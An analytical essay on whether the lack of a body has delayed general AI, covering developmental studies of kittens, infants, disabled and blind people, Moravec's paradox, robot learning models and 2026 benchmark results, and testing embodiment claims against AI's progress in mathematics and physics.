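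In mathematics, by contrast, AI has proved major theorems, even though we might have expected models to be held back by a lack of visual imagery, which sometimes helps people solve mathematical problems. Models can therefore reason at a very high level without ever having moved a limb, although movement is where Xu and colleagues found the largest gap between models' concepts and people's. Most current models have also trained on images, so their success doesn't show how far text alone could take them.

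One of AI's clearest failures at desk work came when models designed evaluations for METR that turned out to be useless, a task that involved no physical objects. If AI were limited mainly by missing sensory concepts, its worst failures at desk work should come in tasks that depend on how things look, feel or move.

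## What people and animals with unusual bodies or senses show

The developmental claim is that a system must learn through a body. No one can test this directly by raising a child without a body, but researchers can study children who can hardly move, people who have never seen, and animals raised to see the world without walking through it. If the claim is true, losing a large part of bodily experience should harm thinking as well as physical skill.

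### Two kittens on a carousel

The best-known evidence for the claim is a 1963 experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein, who raised kittens in the dark and put them in pairs on a lit carousel for three hours a day. One kitten walked, and its movement carried the other around, so both saw much the same scene. Held and Hein then tested them on a visual cliff, a glass-topped table with a surface just under the glass on one side and a long drop on the other. The kittens that had walked avoided the deep side, but those that had only ridden treated both sides alike.

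*Rediscovering Richard Held* (Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo, 2020) describes the follow-up experiments. In one, kittens used one eye while walking and the other while riding. They later passed the cliff test with the walking eye and failed it with the riding eye, so riding had not simply made them timid. In another, kittens switched from riding to walking. They learned to stretch out their legs towards an approaching surface, but took longer than kittens that had always walked.

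Other researchers had trouble repeating the main result. Richard Walk and his colleagues suspected that the riders had paid less attention. They gave some kittens toy cars to watch and let others drive a cart by lifting their heads to close a switch. Both groups learned to tell the deep side from the shallow one without walking, while kittens with nothing interesting to look at did not. This shows that kittens don't have to walk to learn about depth. It doesn't show that they can learn without moving, because all the kittens could still move their heads and eyes, as Froese and Ortiz-Garin (2020) point out in *Where Is the Action in Perception?*

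A more recent experiment fixed the heads of pairs of mice in front of screens. One mouse changed the scene by walking on a ball, and the other saw the same changes whatever it did. The visual area of the second mouse's brain did not develop normally. However, that mouse could still try to walk, and what it saw often did not match its movements. Such misleading signals may be worse for learning than no signals about movement at all.

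Even if we accept Held and Hein's result in full, it is about using sight to guide the legs. The kittens that were carried may have seen depth without having learned how to respond to it. The result is a good reason to let a robot practise moving, but it is little evidence on whether a system without legs can learn to reason.

### Crawling and the hidden toy

Joseph Campos and his colleagues studied how infants keep track of objects, which is closer to thinking. In a standard test, an infant repeatedly finds a toy in one place, then watches an adult hide it in another. Infants of eight or nine months often still search where they found it before.

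*The role of locomotion in psychological development* (Anderson, Campos and colleagues, 2013) reviews this research. In one study of infants who were all eight and a half months old, 76% of those who had been crawling or using a baby walker for at least nine weeks searched in the right place after a three-second delay, compared with 13% of those who could not yet move around. Infants who dragged themselves along on their bellies did no better than those who could not move around, perhaps because the effort left them little attention for their surroundings.

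Two studies make it less likely that infants who crawl early do better on the test just because they are maturing faster in general. In one, infants in Beijing started to crawl two to four months later than American infants usually do, and they got much better at the test after they started, whatever their age. In the other, seven infants with spina bifida, a defect of the spine that delays crawling, found a hidden toy on 14% of trials before they could crawl and on 64% afterwards. But seven is a very small sample, and infants improve at many things over a few months even without crawling.

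The best evidence that movement is a cause comes from an experiment on fear of heights. Researchers randomly chose some infants who could not yet crawl and let them drive a small motorised cart with a joystick. When the researchers later lowered the infants over the deep side of a visual cliff, the hearts of those who had driven sped up more than the hearts of those who had not. Anderson and colleagues had not yet run such an experiment on the search for hidden objects, and they admit they have not shown that crawling makes infants better at it. They also accept that infants could get the relevant experience in other ways.

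An experiment with children aged four to six suggests that deciding where to go matters more for learning a space than walking through it. The children toured a large room and later had to find objects in it. Some walked alone, some walked with an adult leading them, some sat in a wheelchair while an adult pushed, and some sat in the wheelchair and told the adult where to go. The children who walked alone and those who gave directions did best. A software agent also decides which file or web page to look at next.

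### Children who never crawled

Spinal muscular atrophy is a genetic disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. Children with type 2 can sit but usually never crawl or walk. If crawling is essential for understanding space, these children should do badly on tests of spatial understanding.

Children with spinal muscular atrophy who had never crawled, walked or driven a motorised wheelchair did at least as well as healthy children on spatial tasks in three studies that Oudgenoeg-Paz and Rivière (2014) summarise in *Self-locomotion and spatial language and spatial cognition*. In the first, 12 children with the disease, aged two and a half on average, had to find an object under one of several cups after the tray had turned half a circle. They did as well as healthy children of the same age. In the second, 14 children with the disease were better than 14 healthy children at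 following an object between three hiding places. In the third, 12 French-speaking children with the disease understood words for spatial relations as well as healthy children did, and were better at using "in front of" and "behind".

The children with the disease did better in the second study, but this may not mean they understood more. *The C-not-B error* reports that the healthy children improved dramatically when the researchers changed the length of the wait before answering. The healthy children had probably been reaching too hastily, which is harder to do with weak muscles. The important finding is that the children with the disease did no worse than the healthy children.

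Their language also develops normally or early. Sieratzki and Woll (2002), in *Toddling into language*, studied children with the disease aged 18 to 35 months. Their vocabulary was normal, but they were ahead in over-regularisation, mistakes such as "goed" for "went". These mistakes are a sign of progress because they show that a child has picked up a rule of grammar. Oudgenoeg-Paz and Rivière suggest that children with the disease use language to get adults to move things for them, and learn from the results much of what other children learn by exploring.

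Children with type 1 spinal muscular atrophy are a harder test because they can do much less with their hands and often can't speak clearly. Zappa, LoMauro and colleagues (2021), in *Intellectual abilities, language comprehension, speech, and motor function in children*, examined a Milan clinic's records of 22 children aged 3 to 11 who had not taken any of the new drugs for it. None had ever sat without support. To test their reasoning, an examiner showed them a pattern with a piece missing and pointed to the possible answers one at a time. The children signalled yes or no, with their eyebrows or eyes if necessary. Their median IQ was 120 and the lowest was 100. The physically weakest children scored as well as the strongest. Thirteen children also completed a grammar test, and their median score was exactly average for their age.

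The high median is unreliable, because the study had no control group and left out children who were in poor health or could not signal yes and no. But these exclusions don't invalidate the results of the children who did well. If children who have barely been able to handle an object can reason normally, human reasoning doesn't depend on a childhood of handling objects. The children were not entirely passive, though, since 15 of the 22 used powered wheelchairs.

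Results from children who have received the new drugs are less encouraging. Gómez-Andrés, Farrar and colleagues (2026), in *285th ENMC international workshop*, surveyed 16 specialist centres about treated children with type 1. The typical estimate was that about a third had delayed language, social difficulties or wider cognitive problems, though estimates ranged from 10% to over 70%. Some children treated before they had symptoms also had unexpected speech and language problems, although they could move almost normally. The experts suspect that the faulty gene affects the developing brain directly, in which case a lack of movement would not be the main cause.

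Biagi, Rinaldi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Gross Motor Function*, found a pattern that fits the developmental claim better. They tested 32 treated children aged 18 to 30 months, whose median cognitive score was 85 (the norm is 100). Children with better hand skills had higher cognitive scores (a correlation of 0.65), while general motor function had no significant link with cognition. Handling objects may help children learn to think, but the same brain circuits may also support both hand skills and thinking, and some of the cognitive tasks required the children to reach for or handle things. The study can't separate these explanations. We also can't compare its scores directly with the untreated children's IQs, because the treated children were younger and took a very different test.

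### What blind people know about appearance

The philosopher John Locke thought a person born blind could not have the idea of a colour. Modern studies suggest that blind people miss some facts about colour but understand a lot about how it works.

Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) compared what 20 adults blind from birth and two groups of sighted adults knew about animals. Participants ordered animals by size and sorted them by shape, skin texture and colour. The groups agreed substantially on everything except colour. If blind people learned about appearance by remembering descriptions, they would be expected to agree with sighted people most about colour, which sighted people found easiest to put into words. The blind participants seemed instead to work out an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it was and where it lived, which sometimes led to mistakes. *Haptic Compensation in Blind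 People's Conceptual Representations* reports that blind and sighted participants both knew that elephants are larger than bears, but only the sighted participants judged bears to be larger than cows.

In a later study of colour, Bedny's group found that blind adults were less likely than sighted ones to answer "yellow" when asked the colour of a banana. But both groups thought two bananas or two stop signs were more likely to share a colour than two cars, gave similar reasons, and made the same kinds of inference about imaginary objects. The blind adults had therefore learned what colour is for and how it varies across kinds of object, which is most of what a person needs to reason about it.

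Blind and sighted people still differ in the details, most of all about animals, which people seldom touch. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, participants were asked to mime words. Blind participants produced fewer gestures than sighted ones for animals, but just as many for things they could handle. Such differences are not necessarily deficiencies. *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision* found that blind and sighted people disagreed about which birds are similar. Sighted city-dwellers tend to judge this by appearance, while experts rely more on behaviour and habitat.

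These results are good evidence that sight is not essential to general intelligence. They are weaker evidence about what people can learn from language alone, because blind people can also learn shapes and sizes by touch. They cannot learn colours that way, and their factual knowledge was poorest about colour.

### Patients who can no longer use tools

Some psychologists think that part of understanding the word "hammer" is the brain re-enacting the movements of hammering. They cite brain scans in which areas that control movement become active when people read or hear words for actions.

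Bradford Mahon and Alfonso Caramazza reviewed the evidence in 2008 and disagreed. Some people with apraxia, a disorder that often follows a stroke, can no longer use a hammer properly even though their muscles work. Several of these patients could still name the tools they could not use and explain their purpose. That should be impossible if knowing how to make the movements is a necessary part of the concept. Mahon and Caramazza think the activity in the scans may instead result from understanding the word. They compare it to Pavlov's dogs, which salivated when they heard a bell but did not need to salivate to hear it.

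They think the movements add detail to an abstract concept, so someone who loses the movements has a poorer idea of a hammer but still has the idea. The patients are good evidence that adults can think about actions they can't perform. But because they had decades of practice with tools before they fell ill, they don't show whether someone could learn the concept without ever using their hands.

### Learning through touch

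An illness left Helen Keller deaf and blind at 19 months. When she was six, her teacher, Anne Sullivan, began spelling words into her palm. One day Sullivan held one of Keller's hands under a pump and spelled "water" into the other, and Keller understood that the finger movements were a name for the water. She went on to earn a university degree and write several books.

Helen Keller, often cited as an example of how much a mind can do with little sensory input, still had touch and movement. She used both at the water pump, where she learned that the word spelled into her hand meant water. She could also see and hear for a year and a half before her illness, and she remembered having a baby word for water from that time.

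The Soviet school for deafblind children at Zagorsk, near Moscow, based its teaching on touch and movement. Alexander Meshcheryakov, the psychologist who led the work, believed that children had to learn practical activities before they could learn language. A teacher would hold a child's hand around a spoon, guide it to the child's mouth, and do less as the child began to take over. The first part of the movement could then become a gesture meaning "eat", and teachers introduced words spelled on the fingers later.

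Four of the school's pupils graduated from Moscow State University in 1977. The philosopher Evald Ilyenkov presented them as proof that the mind develops through practical activity with other people. Critics replied that the four had not been deafblind from birth. Alexander Suvorov, one of the four, could hear until he was about nine, so he had learned to speak in the ordinary way. Children who are deafblind from birth would be a better test, but the conditions that cause deafblindness often affect the brain as well, so it is hard to tell why a child has not learned to speak.

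Deafblind learners are evidence that people can develop highly capable minds without sight or hearing for most of their lives, but not that they can do so without a body. If anything, the methods at Zagorsk suggest that touch and movement become more important when sight and hearing are missing.

### What every learner kept

| Learners | What they lacked | What they kept |
|---|---|---|
| Kittens that rode | Walking during exposure to light | Sight, and movement of the head and eyes |
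| Children with type 2 atrophy | Crawling and walking | All the senses, speech and some use of the hands |
| Children with type 1 atrophy | Most movement, and often clear speech | All the senses, and a way to signal yes and no |
| Adults blind from birth | Sight | Hearing, touch and normal movement |
| Patients with apraxia | Skilled use of tools | The senses, and decades of earlier practice |
| Keller and the Zagorsk graduates | Sight and hearing, after early childhood | Touch, smell and movement |

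Studies of blind people show that other sources of information can replace sight, and studies of children with muscular atrophy show that other sources can replace crawling. But everyone in these studies still had some senses or movement, so the findings don't show that a mind could develop with neither.

Unlike an untrained neural network, all of them also had a living body that felt hunger and pain, and a brain that evolution had shaped for dealing with the physical world. A child who can't move may need little experience of space because the brain is prepared to learn about it. We can't learn from these studies how much experience a network would need without that preparation.

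The human cases therefore can't refute the developmental claim, but they greatly limit how much of a body it can require. A child who watches, listens and answers by moving an eyebrow can learn to reason normally. If that is enough bodily experience, a lab could provide something similar without building robots with skilled hands, since a software agent can already take in images and sound, make choices and see the results. Supporters of the claim could reply that the living body or the evolved brain is what matters. In that case, giving an AI a robot body would not solve the problem either, because a robot has neither.

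## Why physical skill has lagged behind reasoning

Robots are well behind the cleverest machines, though we might expect them to lead if a body were a shortcut to intelligence. In November 2026, when AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, Google DeepMind released a robot model that could sweep rubbish into a dustpan 52% of the time, up from never, according to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026). This gap matters for forecasts of AGI only if machines without physical skill also lack something they need for thinking. Robots may instead simply be hard to build and train.

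### Moravec's paradox

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was "comparatively easy" to make computers do as well as adults on intelligence tests, but hard or impossible to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move around. Researchers call this Moravec's paradox.

Moravec's explanation, like Brooks's, was evolutionary. Animals have been sensing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so the parts of the brain that do this are extremely good at it, and we don't notice the effort. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and he thought it seems hard only because people are still bad at it.

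Moravec also blamed weak computers. *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* describes a hypothetical brain rewired into 10 billion arithmetic circuits, each doing 100 calculations a second. It would be a million times faster than early computers, which looked clever at arithmetic only because people use their brains so inefficiently for it. Those early machines were far too weak to match human sight. Moravec (1998) recalled in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* that he had forecast in *Mind Children* that a $10,000 personal computer would reach humanlike performance in forty years, or 2028.

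Moravec's paradox suggests that a machine could reason well long before it could move well. But in explaining it, Moravec also called reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought" and believed it works only because much older sensorimotor knowledge supports it. If machines also needed such knowledge, a system without it should reason badly. AI's proofs of major theorems fit the paradox but count against this part of the explanation, at least for mathematics.

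### Evolution, data and practice

Erdil (2024) points out in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* that evolution can't have written skills directly into the brain's connections, because the genome is too small. By his figures, the human genome holds about 400 megabytes, while recording the strength of the brain's 100 trillion connections would take about 100 terabytes, 250,000 times as much. Evolution must instead have improved the brain's design and its way of learning. It would have done this most for skills that are both old and valuable for survival, such as seeing and moving.

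Erdil suggests that the paradox surprises people because they judge how hard a task is by how far the best performers outdo everyone else. The best mathematicians are far better at mathematics than the average person, but most people handle a cup about equally well. In December 2024 he predicted that AI would automate software engineering and the abstract parts of mathematics and research before the work of mechanics, plumbers and surgeons, and so far that order looks right.

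Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, denies that the paradox can predict anything. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, he argues that researchers take little interest in tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as noughts and crosses, or hard for both, such as predicting share prices. The remaining tasks are easy for one and hard for the other, which makes the paradox look like a law. This is a good objection to treating the paradox as a general law, but it doesn't refute the narrower observation that machines learned to do mathematics before housework.

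Narayanan also thinks reasoning is easy for machines only in closed domains with fixed rules, such as chess. The results of 2026 partly support him, since AI has been much less impressive at designing experiments than at writing proofs, which computers can check.

His best evidence against the evolutionary explanation is computer vision, which people used to cite as an example of the paradox. Around 2012, deep learning on graphics chips made computers much better at recognising objects. Sight evolved very long ago, so a skill's age alone can't keep machines from acquiring it.

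Walking is a similar case. Animals walked on land hundreds of millions of years before any had human hands, so on Moravec's account walking should be harder to build into robots than skilled use of the hands. It has been easier. Joydeep Biswas, a roboticist at the University of Texas at Austin, told a panel convened by AIhub (2026) that most modern humanoids walk with controllers that learned in simulation, where a robot can fall thousands of times without breaking. Simulators are much better at modeling a foot's contact with the floor than fingers handling a pile of laundry.

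These cases suggest that the availability of data and easy ways to practice predicts AI's progress on a skill better than how long ago the skill evolved. Evolution may still explain why people need so little data or practice.

Bad hardware is another possible explanation. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) reports that mechanical hands are far less dexterous than human ones and that a strong wind can trouble a state-of-the-art humanoid. One way to tell a weak body from a weak controller is to let a person operate the robot. Physical Intelligence, an American company that builds general-purpose robot models, did this with a pair of heavy industrial arms that its model had never used for laundry. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model folded a T-shirt with these arms about as well as expert human operators did on their first attempts by remote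 control. The arms had simple two-jawed grippers, so poor hands don't prevent a robot from folding a shirt, though they may prevent finer work.

Practice in the real world is also slow and expensive. If a language model writes a bad program during training, the developer loses a little computing time, but a robot that makes a mistake can break a plate or injure someone. Customers need robots to be very reliable, too. Rachman and colleagues calculate that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and gets 99% of them right still makes 100 mistakes a day.

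### LeCun's four-year-old

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has supported the training-data claim, that text leaves out too much about the physical world, with a calculation. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. He estimates that the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second, so the child has received

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 bytes ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes.

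LeCun estimates that a small child has seen around 10¹⁴ bytes of data, about as much as the text used to train a large language model. He concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

The amount of text has grown since. Yao Maoqing, a partner at the Chinese robot maker AgiBot, said in July 2026 that leading models now train on a data set on the order of 100 trillion word fragments, according to 虎嗅网's *六位具身智能大佬同台* (2026), an account of a forum in Shanghai. At about four bytes each, that is 4 × 10¹⁴ bytes, or three and a half times the child's total. If only the number of bytes mattered, language models would already be ahead of the child. LeCun could answer that the kind of data matters more, which is plausible, but then the calculation does little to support his conclusion.

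Bytes are a poor measure of information. A child who looks at a wall for a minute receives 120 megabytes and learns almost nothing new. Ordinary compression can shrink video more than a hundredfold because each frame is so similar to the last, although the retina removes some of this repetition before the signal reaches the optic nerve. LeCun replies that repetition helps a learner, since a system can learn structure only if it can predict some parts of the data from others. That is true, but it doesn't show that a learner needs 10¹⁴ bytes of repetitive data.

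People born blind miss nearly all of the visual data in LeCun's calculation and still learn to reason normally, so general intelligence doesn't require that data.

His comparison is more useful as evidence about how efficiently children learn. Yao estimated that a robot able to work in a new place without extra training might need 100 million hours of data. That is 6,250 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake. So even when current methods learn from data about the physical world, they seem to need far more of it than a child does.

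Rachman and colleagues cite a projection that manufacturers will ship about 82,000 humanoids in 2026. If each recorded eight hours of useful work a day, together they would reach the total of 100 million hours in about five months. But most can't yet do enough useful work to record. Customers won't use robots until the models improve, and improving the models requires data from robots at work.

Developers have partial substitutes for data collected on robots. Simulations differ from reality, and internet videos often don't show the fingers and never record how hard they press. People can also carry out tasks with a handheld gripper that records their movements. Gordon Cheng of the Technical University of Munich doubts that robots need so much data. His group has robots watch people slice bread or sort oranges and work out the purpose of each action, which he says takes far fewer examples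 (Yicai Global's *Embodied AI Lags LLMs by at Least Five Years, Experts Say* (2026)).

### How a robot model turns words into movements

Most general-purpose robots now use vision-language-action models, which take in pictures and an instruction and produce movements. Ai and colleagues describe one such model, Physical Intelligence's π0.7. Its developers started with Gemma 3, a Google model with 4 billion weights that was already trained on text and images. They added a network of 860 million weights, which they call the action expert, to produce the movements.

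The model receives images from up to four cameras, a few seconds of earlier images, the angles of the robot's joints and an instruction such as "peel vegetables". The action expert starts with random numbers and refines them in five steps into a sequence of 50 commands, enough for one second of movement on most of the company's robots. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 commands, then the model receives new images and produces a new sequence. Starting from random numbers lets the model produce one of several good movements instead of their average. For example, a robot may be able to reach around a cup on the left or the right, but the average of those two movements would knock the cup over.

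Training resembles text prediction. For each moment in a recording, the model learns to give a high probability to the movement that came next. In symbols, the developers adjust the weights to maximise the average of

log π(*a* | *o*, *C*),

where *a* is the next short sequence of movements, *o* is what the robot has just sensed and *C* is the prompt. (For the action expert, they use a method that approximates this.) Many of the recordings come from people operating robots by remote control. Others come from robots working alone, from videos filmed by people doing chores, and from the web.

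A model that copied every recording would also copy the mistakes. The developers therefore label each recording with its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and whether the robot made an error. When they use the model, they ask for quality 5 and no errors. This lets the model learn from failures without being asked to repeat them.

### Predicting the world first

A vision-language-action model generates a robot's movements directly from visual input. A world model predicts how the surroundings will change, including in response to the robot's own actions. The robot can use these predictions to compare possible actions and choose the one with the best predicted result.

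LeCun's main research programme is world models, and he founded a company to pursue it after leaving Meta. He thinks predicting every pixel of a future scene is wasteful, because details such as the exact movement of leaves are unpredictable and rarely matter. His method, called a joint embedding predictive architecture, turns the present scene into a list of numbers and predicts the list for a later scene. To plan, the system searches for actions whose predicted list is closest to the list for the goal.

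Meta tested this in 2025 by training V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of internet video and then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. Given a picture of the goal, the model could pick up and move objects in laboratories that weren't in its training data. The tasks were simple, but 62 hours is a tiny fraction of Yao's 100 million, which suggests that passive video can replace much of a robot's own experience.

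Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, founded World Labs to build what she calls spatial intelligence. Its models generate three-dimensional scenes that people can explore and that developers could also use to train robots. Unlike LeCun's models, which discard visual detail, Li's have to produce it because the scene is the product.

Some roboticists have begun to say that world models will replace vision-language-action models. Ren Zhiyi of Physical Intelligence disagreed at the Shanghai forum, and his company already combines the two. In its π0.7, a separate world model generates an image of what the scene should look like a few seconds later, and the main model works out how to reach that state. Ma Yecheng's company, Dyna Robotics, has shifted its effort towards world models because he finds them more efficient on some tasks that need high success rates.

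World models fit the training-data claim better than the developmental claim, because much of what they learn comes from watching.

### What robots could do in 2026

Robots can now do many household tasks, but their success depends heavily on how familiar the task and setting are. Ai and colleagues tested the robot model π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data, giving it sequences of three to six instructions for tidying, cleaning up spills and using furniture. They report high success at following instructions, significantly better than that of two earlier models. When a person coached it step by step, it could also load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task it had not been trained on.

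Results on standard tests are less impressive. *Rethinking Visual-Language-Action Model Scaling* (2026) compares four models on two simulated tests after the same additional training. All four scored above 93% on LIBERO, an older test, but between 36% and 50% on RoboCasa, a harder set of everyday tasks. A high score on one test is therefore a poor guide to how well a robot would do in a real kitchen.

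| Task or test | Setting | Model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | Simulation | π0.5 | 96.9% |
| RoboCasa | Simulation | π0.5 | 41.4% |
| X2Real, familiar conditions | Simulation | DreamZero | 4.85% |
| Closing a toolbox | Real robot | Gemini Robotics 2.5 | 93% |
| Moving a hanging mug to a table | Real robot | Gemini Robotics 2.5 | 75% |
| Sweeping rubbish into a dustpan | Real robot | Gemini Robotics 2.5 | 52% |
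| Sorting car parts | Car factories | Gemini Robotics 2.5 with a planning model | 96% |

*X2Real* (2026) introduces a test of the same name and reports that all four models it covers did worse when conditions differed from those in training. DreamZero completed few tasks but often got part of the way, with an average progress score of 34. One of the four models belongs to the test's developers, but that gives them no obvious reason to understate how well all four performed.

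According to *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), earlier studies found that moving a camera or changing an object's starting position usually reduces these models' performance more than new lighting or a new background does. Some of these failures seem odd by human standards, since a person can still pick up a cup after tilting their head. The models have learned a lot about what objects look like but less about how objects are arranged in space.

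Even so, progress has been fast. Constantin (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind’s Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids* that in July the company's previous model could control a whole humanoid, but its dexterity still lagged. Less than four months later, Parada (2026) announced its successor in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*. The company says success rates on more than 200 tasks rose by 30% to 100% relative to an earlier baseline.

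The 96% in the table comes from production lines at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany, where a humanoid picked metal brackets out of bins and put them in order. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that this was a proof of concept and that Google had not disclosed the number of trials or the speed of the line. A 4% failure rate would mean one failure in every 25 attempts, which is a lot for a car factory.

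### When roboticists expect a breakthrough

At the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August 2026, Zhang Jianzhong, who runs the chipmaker Moore Threads, said that the models behind robots were "at least five years behind" language models. He pointed out that most have around seven billion weights, while earlier language models had passed a hundred billion, and that many teams train robot models on a few dozen chips. His company makes such chips, so he has an interest in saying that robotics needs more of them, but the difference in size is real. Experts at the conference expected large-scale use in three to eight years, depending on the application (Yicai Global).

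Six specialists at the Shanghai forum a month earlier forecast when robots would have their "ChatGPT moment". Yao said two years, and the others gave dates of up to five years. Only Yao defined the term, as the point when a robot can work without special preparation, understand open-ended instructions and succeed at common tasks 70–80% of the time. That definition is specific enough to test, but the standard is low, since few people would keep a household appliance that failed so often. The only academic on the panel gave the latest single date, five years. This is consistent with the suspicion that people with products to sell give earlier dates, though six people are too few to establish it. If the breakthrough takes one to three times as long as forecast, as may have been the case with lab leaders' predictions, it will arrive in two to 15 years.

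Not every roboticist's forecast has moved later. Jie Tan, a director of robotics at Google DeepMind, says that three years ago he would not have expected robots in daily life in his lifetime. A year later he thought they might be ten years away, and he now says five to ten.

### China's other route

The Chinese government is investing in robots partly because it sees them as a route to AGI. *China's Embodied AI* (2025), from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, describes national and local government support, including large innovation centres linked to leading universities and companies. Many American and European researchers expect AGI to come from language models and their extensions. The Chinese approach is broader and includes intelligence that develops as a body and brain interact with their surroundings.

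China's policy is weak evidence that intelligence needs a body. China has good commercial reasons to build robots even if they contribute nothing to AGI, and CSET lists economic growth as one of the policy's two goals. The Chinese concept of embodiment also includes virtual environments, so software agents could count as embodied. The policy makes more sense as a hedge. If language models stall for lack of physical experience, China will have the factories, robots and data to supply it, and the robots would still have commercial value if the models don't stall.

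The policy could eventually show whether physical experience is a faster route to general intelligence. If it is, Chinese systems trained through robots should at some point overtake language models at reasoning. Zhang estimates that these systems are still years behind.

### Which way skills transfer

Language models have helped robots. The robot model π0.7 was built on a model trained on text and images, and it can follow a request to pick up "an object I would use to eat soup". A model can learn what people eat soup with much more easily from the web than from a robot's recordings.

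General-purpose models can control robots without robot training for the specific task. In Rao (2026), *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics*, Google's Argon model directs a robot arm to turn a fallen mug upright and put a napkin in it. It also controls a four-legged robot that has to step on a pedal to open a bin, after first building a simulation of the bin to practise in. These are Google's own demonstrations, and the arm came with ready-made commands such as "grasp" and "place" and with coordinates drawn on the camera image. Argon selected the actions, while other software handled the fine movements. Even so, Argon learned mostly from data other than robot experience, and it evidently learned a good deal about objects such as mugs and pedals.

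The lack of a body could explain late forecasts of AGI only if training on robots or video also made a model better at tasks such as choosing a research question or checking a legal argument. If this training improves only robots, a lab that skips it loses nothing that most definitions of AGI require.

There is much less evidence that learning to control robots improves a model's reasoning. The experiments on π0.7 measure how well it controls robots, not whether it has become better at algebra. Its design doesn't suggest that the developers expected it to. They prevented the action expert's training from changing the larger network, which learns from a simplified code for movements instead, and they kept some ordinary text and questions about images in the training data. Earlier comparisons also found that training models on images had little effect on what they knew, although it sometimes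 helped them use their knowledge better.

Supporters of the embodiment explanation can fairly reply that nobody has tried training a model on physical experience at scale. Robot models are small, and their physical experience is tiny compared with the text used to train language models. Language models also showed little general ability until developers made them much larger. A proper test would be to train two large models on the same text, give one millions of hours of physical experience and the other an equal amount of extra computation on ordinary data, and compare them on desk work.

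## Testing the embodiment explanation against what happened

Nobody has yet compared two large models that differ only in their physical experience, so for now we have to judge the embodiment explanation by what systems without bodies have and have not done. The fact that AI lacks a body is not enough to show that this has delayed AGI, because language models also lack a sense of smell, and nobody thinks that has delayed it.

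A good explanation of late forecasts should fit the size of the delay. Lab leaders' predicted dates were mostly too early by months or a few years, and Todd's rule of thumb is that what they expected within six months took six to 18 months. The explanation should also account for the abilities that have lagged without ruling out those that came early, such as proving major theorems. It should do both better than rival explanations, which include the lack of continual learning, the difficulty of practising or checking some kinds of work, and forecasters' optimism.

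### From "never" to "late"

Taken literally, the necessity claim implies that AGI without a body will never arrive, so it does not explain a delay. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that Yann LeCun similarly considers large language models a dead end. If he is right, forecasts that rely on them will never come true, even years late. The date of AGI would then depend on how fast world models, his alternative, improve.

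To get from "never" to "late", a supporter has to add a claim about how long it will take to overcome the barrier. Suppose that labs work on the software and the body at the same time, that the software takes *S* years, and that the body, with whatever the system must learn through it, takes *B* years. AGI arrives after the longer of the two periods, so the body adds

max(0, *B* − *S*)

years. If a lab leader forecasts AGI in two years and the software really takes three, the forecast is a year late whatever happens with robots. A body that takes five years adds two more years. A body that takes two and a half adds nothing.

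Short delays are hard to explain by the lack of a body. For the body to make a forecast six months late, *B* would have to exceed *S* by about six months, which would be a coincidence for two projects with such different problems. Some roboticists put robot models at least five years behind language models, and a gap that large should make forecasts miss by many years. That may still happen, since most forecasts of AGI are unresolved. But progress has so far run at roughly 70–90% of the pace forecast in *AI 2027*, which suggests that the forecast was mildly optimistic more than that the field has stalled.

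Bakshi lists 23 candidate constraints on general intelligence, from symbol grounding to the incentives agents face when they deal with one another, and argues that no single advance can meet them all. If even a few of these are real and separate, giving AI a body would not be enough to produce AGI, and the lack of one could not explain the whole delay.

### What each claim led us to expect

The four claims also have consequences for software-only systems that fall short of AGI, and we can compare these with the record.

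The necessity claim is only about general intelligence, so even a very strong narrow system would not contradict it. But the usual arguments for it, such as Dreyfus's argument about relevance, apply to any demanding problem for which nobody has written the rules. If they are right, software-only systems should stall well below human level on unfamiliar problems. If the developmental claim is right, systems should fail worst where they have to learn by acting and seeing what happens. The training-data claim implies a more uneven record, with good results on subjects people have written down and poor results on the rest. The definitional claim implies nothing about how well a system can think.

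| Claim | What we would expect of software-only systems | What had happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | A ceiling below human level on unfamiliar problems | No such ceiling in mathematics, theoretical physics calculations or unfamiliar games |
| Developmental | Failure at learning through action | Near-perfect scores on games that an agent can learn only by playing |
| Training-data | Strength in well-documented subjects and weakness in undocumented physical detail | A fairly good fit, though some of the failures have nothing to do with the physical world |
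| Definitional | Failure at physical jobs, whatever happens at a desk | Correct, but compatible with any result in desk work |

### Mathematics and physics

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that independent mathematicians announced the next day that several checking programs had confirmed it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who noted that only a week earlier forecasters had still expected a proof in 2035.

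A body seems less useful in mathematics than in any other subject, so physics should be a harder test for a system that has never touched anything. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems collected from specialists in fields from fluid dynamics to gravitation. A world expert could typically solve one in about a day or less. One problem is to find the width of the main structures that form near the surface of a flat plate as a fluid flows over it. To solve it, an agent has to simulate the flow and measure the result.

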